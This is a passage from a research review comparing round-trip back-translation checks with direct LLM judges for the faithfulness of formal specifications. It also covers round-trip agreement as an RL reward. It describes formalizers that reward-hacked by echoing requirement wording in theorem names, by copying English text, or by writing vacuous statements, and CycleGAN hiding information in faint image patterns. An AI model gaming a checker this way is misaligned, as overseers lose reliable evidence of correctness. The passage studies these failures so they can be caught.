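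| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge with the list of rewrites and mismatches | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
| claimcheck, comparer also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |

Sonnet was also the direct judge. claimcheck beat it by between 8.2 and 9.8 points, and by between 4.2 and 6.0 points when the direct judge had the same list as claimcheck's comparer. The second comparison is fairer, because much of the first gap comes from the extra information in the comparer's prompt. On the Lean rows, claimcheck corrected 148 of the errors made by the direct judge with the list and introduced 91 new ones.

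### More faithful specifications accepted, and sometimes more wrong ones

Most of the gain comes from accepting more faithful specifications. That is useful, but a check is supposed to stop unfaithful ones, and macro recall can rise even when the check stops fewer of them. For Lean and Dafny, the published figures are enough to calculate how often the check accepts faithful specifications and how often it rejects unfaithful ones.

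| Method | Faithful rows accepted (a) | Unfaithful rows accepted (r) | Odds multiplier for a pass (a/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, direct judge with list | 70.5% | 4.1% | 17 |
| Lean, claimcheck | 87.4% | 11.6% | 7.5 |
| Dafny, direct judge with list | 85.6% | 7.7% | 11 |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 91.7% | 5.5% | 17 |

On Lean, claimcheck accepted nearly three times as many unfaithful specifications as the direct judge did. With a prior of 0.7, a specification is faithful with probability 0.98 if the direct judge accepts it and 0.95 if claimcheck does. On Dafny, claimcheck accepted fewer unfaithful specifications than the direct judge, but the difference in r is only about 4 of 182 rows. On Isabelle and Rocq, claimcheck rejected slightly fewer of the unfaithful rows than the direct judge did, though most defects there are plain negations and so very easy to catch.

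The kind of defect may explain the Lean result. About half of the unfaithful Lean rows have a changed number or inequality, and a back-translation can easily translate "more than" as "at least". Some of the labels could also be wrong. Amster and colleagues acknowledge that such a change occasionally leaves the meaning intact, in which case it is correct to accept the row.

The better method depends on how good the formalizer is. Suppose 950 of 1,000 Lean specifications are faithful. At the rates above, the direct judge would reject about 280 faithful specifications and accept 2 unfaithful ones, while claimcheck would reject about 120 and accept 6. If people have to review every rejection, avoiding 160 false alarms might be worth accepting 4 more unfaithful specifications, but not if an error could be dangerous.

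### What the hiding itself contributes

The comparison with a direct judge changes several things at once. To isolate the effect of hiding the requirement, Amster and colleagues showed it to claimcheck's back-translator and kept everything else the same. Macro recall fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, but recall on unfaithful rows fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. The acceptance rate for faithful rows stayed the same or rose. On Dafny, that raises r from 5.5% to between 11% and 15% and lowers the odds multiplier from 17 to about 7 or 8.

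This is the best evidence for hiding the requirement. The drop appears in all four languages, and a drop is what we would expect if the back-translator were echoing what it had read. Hiding the requirement also requires nothing extra when a system already back-translates.

The case against direct judges is weaker. As a direct judge on Lean, Sonnet accepted only 4% of unfaithful specifications and rejected 30% of faithful ones. This is the opposite of what would be expected if reading the requirement made it too likely to accept specifications. Its main problem seems to have been rejecting specifications because of unfamiliar but harmless structure.

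Back-translation probably helps with that, because it turns awkward logic into ordinary English. When Amster and colleagues removed this step, macro recall fell by 2.8 to 6.0 points. They tested this on the version whose comparer also sees the specification, because without a back-translation the ordinary comparer would have nothing to compare with the requirement. They did not test a direct judge that first writes out its own account of the specification, so some of the benefit could come from the extra writing rather than from separating the two roles.

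Hiding the specification from the comparer is a separate choice. Showing it lowered macro recall by 1.4 to 4.5 points, because the comparer rejected more faithful rows. But on Lean, the comparer also accepted only 6% to 8% of unfaithful rows instead of 11.6%, so a pass became stronger evidence of faithfulness.

### Stronger judges gain little

Amster and colleagues repeated the tests with three other models as judge and comparer, and kept Haiku as the back-translator. In these runs, the comparer could also see the specification. The Lean results were:

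| Judge or comparer | Direct judge | Direct judge with list | claimcheck, comparer sees specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 54.7 | 55.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4 | 72.8 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

DeepSeek gained 27 points and Gemini almost nothing. In every language, Gemini's claimcheck score was within a point of its score as a direct judge with the list. Gemini alone did far better than Sonnet with claimcheck, so choosing a stronger judge mattered more than adding a back-translator.

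Gemini may have largely ignored the back-translation, since it could read the specification directly. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how a strong comparer would perform if it had Haiku's English but not the specification. It could do worse, because it would have no way to correct Haiku's mistakes.

### One model in both roles

In another run, Gemini filled both roles, replacing Haiku as the back-translator. Macro recall was the same on Dafny and at most 1.1 points lower in the other three languages, with every difference well within the margin of error.

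Gemini was the back-translator and the comparer, but not the formalizer. People wrote the original specifications, and the defects came from Clover's test set or from fixed rules, so there was no formalizer's misconception for the back-translator to share. The result therefore does not show that a model can safely check its own specifications.

The run is also a weak test of combining the two roles it did combine. Gemini could already judge about 95% of the rows correctly without any back-translation, so changing the back-translator could make little difference. Gemini may also translate better than Haiku, which could have offset some harm from using one model twice. The main experiments can't settle the question either, because Haiku and Sonnet both come from Anthropic.

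Hiding the requirement would prevent only one kind of error, in which the back-translator copies the requirement's wording into its translation. It wouldn't remove a shared misconception. A back-translator that interprets Lean's `1/3` as one third will report a cube root whether or not it has seen the requirement for one.

### Tests on specifications that models wrote

Three other groups compared round trips with direct judges on specifications written by language models, where some of the errors were the formalizer's own. None found a clear advantage for a simple round trip.

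Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, used problems from China's national college entrance exam. People labelled each Lean statement as right or wrong, and DeepSeek-V3 filled every role in the checks. The results are in terms of precision (the share of accepted statements that are faithful), recall (the share of faithful statements accepted, or a) and F1, which combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

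| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

The round trip lost on F1 because it rejected half of the faithful statements. It was much better at stopping wrong ones. For every 100 faithful statements in the sample, the direct judge accepted all 100 along with about 37 unfaithful ones, while the round trip accepted 50 along with about 4. A pass from the round trip therefore multiplied the odds of faithfulness by nearly five times as much as a pass from the direct judge. (One sentence in the paper treats low recall as missed inconsistencies, which would reverse this reading. But Yu and colleagues later use precision to mean the reliability of accepted statements, which fits the definitions above.)

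LeanScorer, the method Yu and colleagues propose, achieved the same precision without hiding the requirement. One model call lists the premises and conclusions in the requirement, and another compares each of them with the Lean statement. LeanScorer rejects the statement if it finds even one major inconsistency. For every 100 faithful statements, it accepted 89, along with about 6 unfaithful ones, so splitting the comparison into small parts helped more than translating back into English.

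Liu and colleagues' clause-by-clause method combines both ideas. Their system, Monty, uses it to score five candidate Java assertions for each requirement. They compared several scoring methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one (guessing gives 0.5).

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Direct judge, with code context | 0.622 |
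| Simple round trip | 0.610 |
| Round trip, clause by clause | 0.618 |
| Round trip, clause by clause, with code context | 0.659 |

All four scores are low, and the simple round trip did no better than the direct judge. The clause-by-clause method scored higher only when the comparer also had the Java method's parameters and documentation. The requirement was not fully hidden from the back-translator in these tests, because its prompt included the Java code around the assertion, and a model can often guess from that code what someone would want to assert.

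These tests are closer than the Gemini run to a model checking its own work, because the whole system ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On the main set of 416 tasks, 85.3% of the system's first candidates were correct. The clause-by-clause check accepted 99.2% of correct candidates, and 88.1% of the candidates it accepted were correct. If the first candidates are typical of all five, r was about 0.78. On 39 human-written requirements, the same calculation gives about 0.65.

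Those rates are alarming, but we can't attribute them entirely to shared misconceptions. The scoring prompt has the comparer ignore fine-grained details and allow reasonable additions such as explicit bounds. A comparer that follows these instructions will accept many small errors even when the back-translation describes them correctly.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) tested stronger models on Lean versions of formulas from a standard online reference for mathematical functions. GPT-5.5 was the direct judge. For the blind check, Gemini 3.1 Pro translated each statement back without seeing the source or the code comments, and GPT-5.5 compared the result with the source. The direct judge caught 155 of 160 planted errors and 15 of 17 errors from the project's own history, while the blind check caught 152 and 13. Of 12 planted errors that dropped part of the source's content, the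 direct judge caught all and the blind check caught 7. On 80 statements, almost all of them correct, the blind check raised 21 alarms and the direct judge raised 15. The blind check also cost nearly twice as much per statement.

Both methods missed an error in a statement about the zeros of a function. The source lists the zeros by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increase. No list of all the zeros can satisfy that assumption, so the theorem was vacuously true. Mei and Douglas found the error only with a mechanical test that replaced the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and showed that the proof still worked.

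### Why the results differ

Claimcheck and Mathesis disagree partly because they use different metrics. F1 doesn't count correct rejections, so it favours lenient judges, while macro recall gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful specifications. If Yu and colleagues had used macro recall, the round trip would have scored higher than the direct judge as long as more than about 60% of their statements were faithful.

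The direct judges also made opposite mistakes, and the benefit of back-translation depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Sonnet rejected too many faithful specifications, and back-translation helped by removing harmless structure. DeepSeek-V3 accepted every faithful statement and many wrong ones, so it had no false rejections for back-translation to fix.

Prompts probably matter too. claimcheck's comparer had a list of harmless rewrites and a plain instruction to decide whether the two texts express the same guarantee. An earlier version of the prompt included instructions to be strict and to flag a mismatch when in doubt, which presumably would have made the comparer reject faithful specifications more often. The material could also contribute, because the faithful specifications in claimcheck's benchmark are human-written or mechanical rewrites of human work, whereas a model may formalize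 a long exam problem in an unusual way that translates back into unfamiliar English.

The origin of the errors also differs, since claimcheck's errors were planted and some in the other tests were not. It is hard to say how much this matters because the models, prompts and measures changed too. A better experiment would take one formalizer's own errors and run a direct judge, a blind round trip and a round trip whose back-translator sees the requirement. It should report a and r separately for each, and repeat the round trips with a back-translator from another model family.

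### Using blind and direct checks together

Blind and direct checks can reject different specifications even when they reject about the same number. Meek and colleagues ran both on Lean statements from a combinatorics textbook. The direct judge flagged 18% of the statements and the blind round trip flagged 19%, but their verdicts differed on about 22%, so they agreed on fewer than half of the statements that either method flagged. The two methods used different models to make the final judgement, so the disagreement isn't purely an effect of hiding the requirement. Experts agreed with 18 of the 20 direct-judge verdicts they sampled from another textbook, but they did not review the round trip's verdicts in the same way.

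Requiring a specification to pass both checks would catch errors that either one misses, but it would also raise more false alarms. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system for formalizing research papers that is designed to limit those false alarms. Theo removes the comments from the Lean code, then runs two blind checks and two direct ones, using a different model for each check in a pair. Another model call reviews every discrepancy the checks report and dismisses those it classifies as false alarms. One confirmed error is enough to reject the statement. The final review can also dismiss real errors, so a lenient reviewer could discard much of what the four checks caught.

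## What happens when agreement becomes a training reward?

Developers can use the round trip to train the formalizer as well as to judge existing specifications. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the score comes from a round trip, the formalizer learns to write specifications whose back-translations match the requirement. Faithful specifications often produce a match, but so do specifications with errors that the back-translator can't detect, and specifications with names from which it can infer the requirement.

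As a crude model, each round of training changes the mix of specifications as much as requiring one more pass did in the earlier table of repeated runs. With the same numbers (70% faithful and 6% with an error that always passes, while 90% of faithful specifications and 30% of ordinary errors pass each time), the pass rate moves as follows:

| Training rounds | Pass the check | Faithful | Errors that always pass |
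|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 70% | 6% |
| 1 | 85% | 83% | 8% |
| 5 | 91% | 87% | 13% |
| 10 | 92% | 80% | 20% |
| 20 | 94% | 59% | 41% |

After the first few rounds, the pass rate keeps rising while the share of faithful specifications falls, so a developer who watched only the pass rate would think the model was steadily improving. If faithful specifications always passed, as shared errors do, training would remove the ordinary errors and leave the ratio of faithful specifications to shared errors unchanged. Real training is messier and often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which would slow both the improvement and the decline.

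### A Lean formalizer trained on agreement

*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (Shebzukhov, 2026), a Stanford course project, based its whole reward on a round trip from English to Lean and back. It fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small open-weight model, separately for each direction on FineLeanCorpus, which contains 509,000 paired English and Lean statements. The formalizer and the back-translator therefore had the same base model and the same source of training data.

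Shebzukhov then froze the back-translator and trained the formalizer further. For a requirement s, a Lean statement l and a back-translator g, the reward was:

$$r(l, s) = \cos\bigl(e(s),\ e(g(l))\bigr)$$

Here e turns a text into a vector, as in the text comparison by Li and colleagues, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The formalizer wrote eight candidates for each of about 7,700 requirements, and the training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compared each candidate with the others in its group:

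$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

In this formula, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes a candidate more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

| Formalizer | FineLeanCorpus, held-out problems | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| 2B model, fine-tuned | 0.513 | 0.422 |
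| 2B model, after reinforcement learning | 0.669 | 0.561 |
| 9B model, fine-tuned | 0.585 | 0.548 |

The gains from reinforcement learning are far too large to be chance, but the scores in the table are averages of the reward itself. The same frozen back-translator and embedding model produced both, so any trick the formalizer learned for raising the reward would also raise the scores. Shebzukhov did not compile the statements or ask people whether they were faithful. The only other measure was the formalizer's loss in predicting the reference Lean text, which rose very slightly, from 0.680 to 0.691. That suggests the model had not drifted far from ordinary Lean, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, since one wrong symbol, such as a type, can make a statement unfaithful.

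The 9B model's scores show that the measure depends little on formalization. According to Shebzukhov, this model kept writing mathematical reasoning in English instead of Lean, but it still scored higher than the fine-tuned 2B model, which did write Lean. On one problem about compact sets, the English reasoning scored 0.688 and the 2B model's Lean statement scored 0.205.

### Higher scores for the same logic

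The appendix prints the Lean statements for four problems before and after reinforcement learning, and the logic did not change in any of them.

| Problem | What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every k ≥ 0 equals a² + b² − c² for some positive a < b < c | Theorem name | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| A sum of binomial coefficients | Theorem name | 0.311 | 0.923 |
| Compact sets of rational numbers | Theorem name and some header lines | 0.205 | 0.832 |
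| An inequality between fractions | Names of the theorem and hypotheses | 0.590 | 0.988 |

In the first problem, the theorem's name changed from `prove` to `prove_for_every_nonnegative_integer_k`, which repeats the requirement's opening words. The back-translator then returned the whole requirement word for word. Shebzukhov calls this reward hacking and points out that a verbatim echo earns the full reward however bad the Lean is. Hiding the requirement from the back-translator gave no protection once the formalizer had learned to put its wording in the theorem's name.

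The statement that earned the perfect score is slightly wrong. Its variables are natural numbers, so Lean returns 0 when a subtraction would give a negative result, as in the withdrawal example. For k = 0, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 therefore satisfy the Lean equation, although 1 + 4 − 9 is −4.

The fraction problem is much worse. It asks for a proof that if a/b + c/d is less than 1, with a + c at most 1982, then the sum falls short of 1 by more than 1/1983³. With natural numbers, Lean rounds each quotient down. The hypothesis then means only that a < b and c < d, so both quotients are 0 and the conclusion reduces to 1 > 0. This trivial theorem scored 0.988 because the back-translator wrote the rounded quotients as ordinary fractions.

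Both errors existed before reinforcement learning, and nothing in the reward favored removing them. Suppose all eight candidates for the fraction problem contain the faulty division, seven score 0.59, and the eighth, which has descriptive names, scores 0.99. The eighth gets an advantage A of about 2.5, and the others get about −0.35. Since all eight share the faulty division, the training signal depends only on the names.

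Another example suggests that the models could have learned such errors from the corpus. The requirement is that the area of a right triangle with integer sides, ½ab, is never a perfect square. The reference statement in FineLeanCorpus uses integer division for `1/2`, which Lean evaluates as 0. This makes the area 0, a perfect square, so the reference is false. The trained formalizer made the same mistake and scored 0.952. This problem was in the held-out set, but similar references in the training data would have taught both models the same misreading.

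Much of the gain may also come from fixing a fault in the back-translator. The appendix covers nine problems for the 2B model. Before reinforcement learning, the back-translator repeated the Lean code in all nine instead of translating it. Afterwards it produced English in seven, and the other two scored only 0.220 and 0.265. Shebzukhov chose the examples by hand, so we can't estimate how common the fault was in the full test sets.

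Shebzukhov considers the PutnamBench gain more trustworthy because scores there rose fairly evenly instead of clustering above 0.8. But the compact-set and fraction examples both come from PutnamBench, so names account for some of that gain too. Rescoring the outputs with neutral names would show how much of the gain remains.

### Hidden information in CycleGAN

CycleGAN, a system that learns to convert between two kinds of image without matched pairs, produced a similar result. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned a photograph into a map, another turned the map back into a photograph, and training penalized any difference from the original.

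The reconstructions were suspiciously accurate. One exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof looked solid grey on the map. The first network had encoded the dots in variations too faint to see. Noise of about 1% of the brightness range changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction.

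Chu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in detail between the two kinds of image. Many photographs correspond to the same map, so a plain map can't contain enough information to recover one of them exactly. Requirements and specifications differ in the same way. A specification's logic doesn't record the requirement's exact wording, but a text comparison gives the back-translation a higher score when it reproduces that wording.

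Names in a specification can carry the wording, as they did in the Lean examples, and comments and redundant clauses could do the same. For example, a formalizer could add the clause `ensures keeps_all_elements(a, b)` to the ordering-only sorting contract and define the predicate so that it is always true. The clause would require nothing, but a back-translator that relied on the predicate's name would report that the output keeps every element.

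CycleGAN trained both networks together, and Chu and colleagues found that the second network became easier to steer with small changes to its input during training. Freezing the back-translator prevents it from adapting like this, but the formalizer can still learn what the frozen back-translator responds to.

*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a newer system that trains translation both from and to formal text. It starts with a certificate, a formal record of why a property holds or fails. One network explains the certificate in English, a second rebuilds it from the explanation, and a program compares the result with the original. To test whether the networks were using a hidden code, the researchers damaged the English before the second network read it. Shuffling the words cut the share of reconstructions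 with no wrong facts from 61.7% to 6.2%, and swapping two names cut it to 17.1%.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the second network was reading the explanation, but that doesn't quite follow, because damaging the text can also break a hidden code, as it did with CycleGAN's. A better test would be to paraphrase the explanation without changing its meaning, since this would probably break a code but should leave a real translation working. The researchers had other protections, including a penalty for departing from reference explanations based on expert-written templates, and they acknowledge that some adaptation between the networks remains possible.

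Machine translation researchers use round-trip rewards too. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model translates in both directions, and the reward measures how many character sequences the back-translated sentence shares with the original. Such a score could favour leaving words untranslated, like "gearbox" in the earlier example.

### Adding a compiler and a judge

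A compiler check would have prevented the 9B model from getting any reward for English prose, but it would have done little about the descriptive names, because Lean accepts almost any name.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, combined a compiler with a direct judge and used no back-translation. A statement earned a reward of 1 if Lean compiled it and a language model, normally DeepSeek-V3, judged it equivalent to the requirement. Otherwise it earned 0. They then removed each part in turn and tested the resulting formalizers on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems:

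- **With the judge alone**, the formalizer learned to copy English from the problem into its answer. The judge accepted 74.66% of the answers, and 0.27% compiled.
- **With the compiler alone**, every answer compiled and the judge accepted none. One typical answer was a theorem named `realPartConstantImpliesConstant` whose entire statement was `False`.

A back-translator that relied on names could have been fooled by the second answer.

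The combined reward avoided both extremes, but the example Huang and colleagues print for it is still badly wrong. One hypothesis requires every set of complex numbers to be open, which is impossible, so the theorem is vacuously true. They don't report whether this answer earned the reward.

The FormaRL paper checks for reward hacking by comparing a model's judgments with human judgments on 100 samples from each of two formalizers. For an existing formalizer, the model accepted 37.4% and the people 25.0%. For one trained with FormaRL, the figures were 50.4% and 38.8%. The model was too generous by about 12 points both times, so the improvement appears to be real. However, the model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the formalizer would have had more opportunity to learn the weaknesses of DeepSeek-V3. Another test partly addresses this. On ProofNet, a formalizer trained with FormaRL led the existing one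 by 12.1 points when Qwen2.5-7B did the scoring and by 9.2 when DeepSeek-V3 did. Overfitting to DeepSeek-V3 would have produced the opposite pattern.

In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a formalizer to write a statement, criticize it and revise it. The final statement earned a reward if it compiled and was accepted by CriticLean-14B, a model trained to judge Lean statements. To keep the critiques from becoming superficial, each one earned a separate reward if another model found it accurate. Removing this second reward made no difference on miniF2F or ProofNet but lowered the score on PutnamBench from 57.3% to 52.1%. Chen and colleagues did not test removing the compiler or CriticLean-14B, so the paper has no equivalent of the FormaRL experiment.

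On 859 statements that experts had labelled, the main judge had an accuracy of 79.1%, a precision of 80.7% and a recall of 87.3%. These figures imply that it accepted about 34% of the wrong statements, so reinforcement learning had many errors to exploit.

There is no consistent sign that the models learned CriticLean's weaknesses. People judged 86.1% of the 8B model's miniF2F statements correct, while CriticLean accepted 92.2%. On ProofNet, both figures were 69.4%. Chen and colleagues also compared their models with the best earlier formalizer of similar size, using both CriticLean and Qwen3-235B as the scorer. The 8B model's average lead was larger with CriticLean (18.0 points against 14.8), as we would expect if it had learned that judge's weaknesses, but the 32B model's lead was smaller (16.7 against 22.6).

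*MathForm* (2026) also requires both compilation and a model's approval, so this has become a common design. But a separate judge can still reward wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimizer whose judge gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those keywords, which raised the scores without adding meaning.

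### Rewards that run the specification

For programs, developers can reward passing tests instead of agreement between texts. A program verifier alone isn't enough, because it can reward code that satisfies a useless contract. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports this problem in Dafny, where the model learned to produce short, repetitive programs for contracts that were too weak or that included a helper function that already computed the answer. A faulty contract that the round trip fails to catch could therefore corrupt the training of a model that writes code.

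*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses weak contracts by testing them against outputs that a given program can't produce. For a sorting program, one test would pair the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty output. The ordering-only contract allows this pair, so it would lose reward whatever its predicates are called. But the method assumes that the program is right, so it can't detect an error that the program and the contract share.

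*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the requirement instead. Its formalizer writes each Lean postcondition in two forms, one that states the condition in logic and one that Lean can run on test cases. The expected outputs come from existing solutions to programming problems, so they don't depend on how the formalizer understood the requirement. Language-model judges then look for faults that the tests miss. After training with this reward, a 27B model met all the criteria on its first attempt for 65.7% of specifications, up from 18.7%. On Verina, a separate benchmark with expert-written references, the figure rose from 57.3% to 91.9%.

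A model can exploit the tests to get a reward, so Wang and colleagues added several rules to prevent this. A specification gets no reward if it treats the test inputs as special cases, and trivially true tests don't count. The model tried to hard-code the tests in only about 0.1% to 0.2% of attempts, but in about 8% it restated an algorithm instead of specifying the result. The researchers set the reward for these restatements at 0.1 because a reward of 0.3 would have been above average in groups where no candidate fully succeeded, and training would have made restatements more common.

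Two of the researchers reviewed 100 specifications that met the criteria after training and found 90 correct. All 10 errors were in the condition that defines valid inputs. An earlier review of 300 problems, which other models had formalized for the benchmark, found 9 in which both forms of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding. Proving the two forms equivalent could not have exposed these errors.

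## Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

Using a different model family for the back-translator or the comparer reduces shared errors only to the extent that the two families make different mistakes. Models from different developers give the same wrong answers less often than models from the same developer, but still far more often than they would by chance.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, averaged across pairs, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Every pair was above the chance rate. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, the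 average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate which shared features go with more agreement. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture (the underlying network design) added 7.6. For pairs of average accuracy, this gives roughly the following rates:

| Pair of models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong |
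|---|---|
| Picking wrong options at random | 13% |
| Different developers and architectures | 40% |
| Same developer and architecture | 54% |

Changing both the developer and the architecture removes about 14 of the 41 points above chance, or a third. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points.

On Helm, accuracy mattered more than developer to how often two models agreed. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. This makes it harder to choose a back-translator, because the most capable alternatives to a strong formalizer may also be the most likely to share its remaining errors.

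Models from different developers can also make nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

Random picking is a low baseline for how often models agree on wrong answers, because a well-written wrong option attracts people and models alike. But the reason two models agree on an error hardly matters for a round-trip check, since a mistake that every family tends to make will pass whichever family does the checking.

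These percentages are also not the rate at which a second model repeats a first model's mistake. In a formal comparison, the second formalizer has to get the specification wrong, and wrong in the same way:

$$P(\text{same mistake} \mid \text{first wrong}) = P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) \times P(\text{same} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

If the second model fails on half of the requirements the first gets wrong, the rates in the table give a repeat rate of 27% within a family and 20% across families. A model from another family may also fail on fewer of those requirements, which would widen the gap.

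### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

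Here c_obs is the observed agreement, the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. To calculate it, we multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products for each question, and average the sums over all questions.

The term c_exp is the agreement we would expect from two unrelated models that are equally accurate. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, then:

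$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{k-1}$$

The first part covers agreement on the right answer, and the rest covers chance agreement on a wrong one. When the number of options, k, varies, Goel and colleagues average 1/(k−1) over the questions.

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, always with full confidence, and give the same answer to 76% of all the questions. The agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65, so CAPA is about 0.31. This means that 76% agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to complete agreement.

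Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether language-model judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation reflects accuracy, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges were between 0.35 and 0.65.

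In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% compared to 41% for the small Qwen model.

The likely mechanism is that a judge without an answer key relies on what it would have answered itself, so it accepts a wrong answer when it shares the mistake. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own developer.

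A comparer that sees only two English texts should have less of this problem, because it doesn't need to know whether either text is true. A direct judge depends on its own understanding of the formal language, so if it misreads Lean's `1/3`, it will approve the same cube root error that the formalizer made.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, switching developers gives less protection against shared errors today than it did with the models in these studies.

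### Tempting answers and faulty tests

Some of this agreement could come from the questions rather than the models. Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to account for that in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They sampled five answers per question from each of 38 models, using questions from ten benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a hard subset of the GPQA science benchmark.

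For each pair, they took the cases where at least one model was wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then subtracted the rate expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. A popular wrong option therefore doesn't by itself make two models look similar.

Average agreement was about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. So pairs of models share more errors than tempting options alone would explain, but the excess is much smaller than it appears when compared with random picking.

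The share of failures in which both models gave the same wrong answer also varied widely between pairs, from 2% to 47% among four example pairs on GPQA-Diamond. Tieman and Markou looked for a way to predict which pairs fail together without using the benchmark answers. They collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program compressed two models' responses together, because texts with similar patterns compress better as a pair than separately. They then removed the part of this measure that depends only on how often each character occurs.

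The fifth of pairs with the most different text patterns had an average excess of 0.086, and the fifth with the most similar patterns had 0.167. When differences in meaning were measured instead, the two averages were nearly equal (0.139 and 0.141). Developers could therefore probably use text patterns to choose pairs whose errors overlap less than average, although even the best group failed together more than chance would predict. The relationship is also fairly weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for capability and meaning. Tieman and Markou did not test whether combining the most different models catches more errors.

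Some apparent shared errors are faults in the test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, but in six of these the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. These cases were exceptional, and every pair of models shared more wrong answers than random picking would produce. But if models from several families all understand a requirement differently from the reference interpretation, somebody should check the reference too.

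Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where models are more likely to give the same wrong answer by chance because the options are fixed, whereas a formalizer can get a specification wrong in many more ways. The models in these tests also all do the same task, as the two formalizers in a formal comparison do. A back-translator does the reverse task, so its errors could overlap with the formalizer's more or less than these figures suggest. Experiments with whole programs are somewhat closer to formalization, since a program, like a specification, is open-ended formal text written from a requirement.

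### Why independent teams make the same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one requirements document without talking to each other. The programs then run on the same inputs, and a majority vote decides the output. If the teams' errors are independent, two programs will rarely fail on the same input, and the vote will correct nearly every error.

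Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities separately write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. Each program was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

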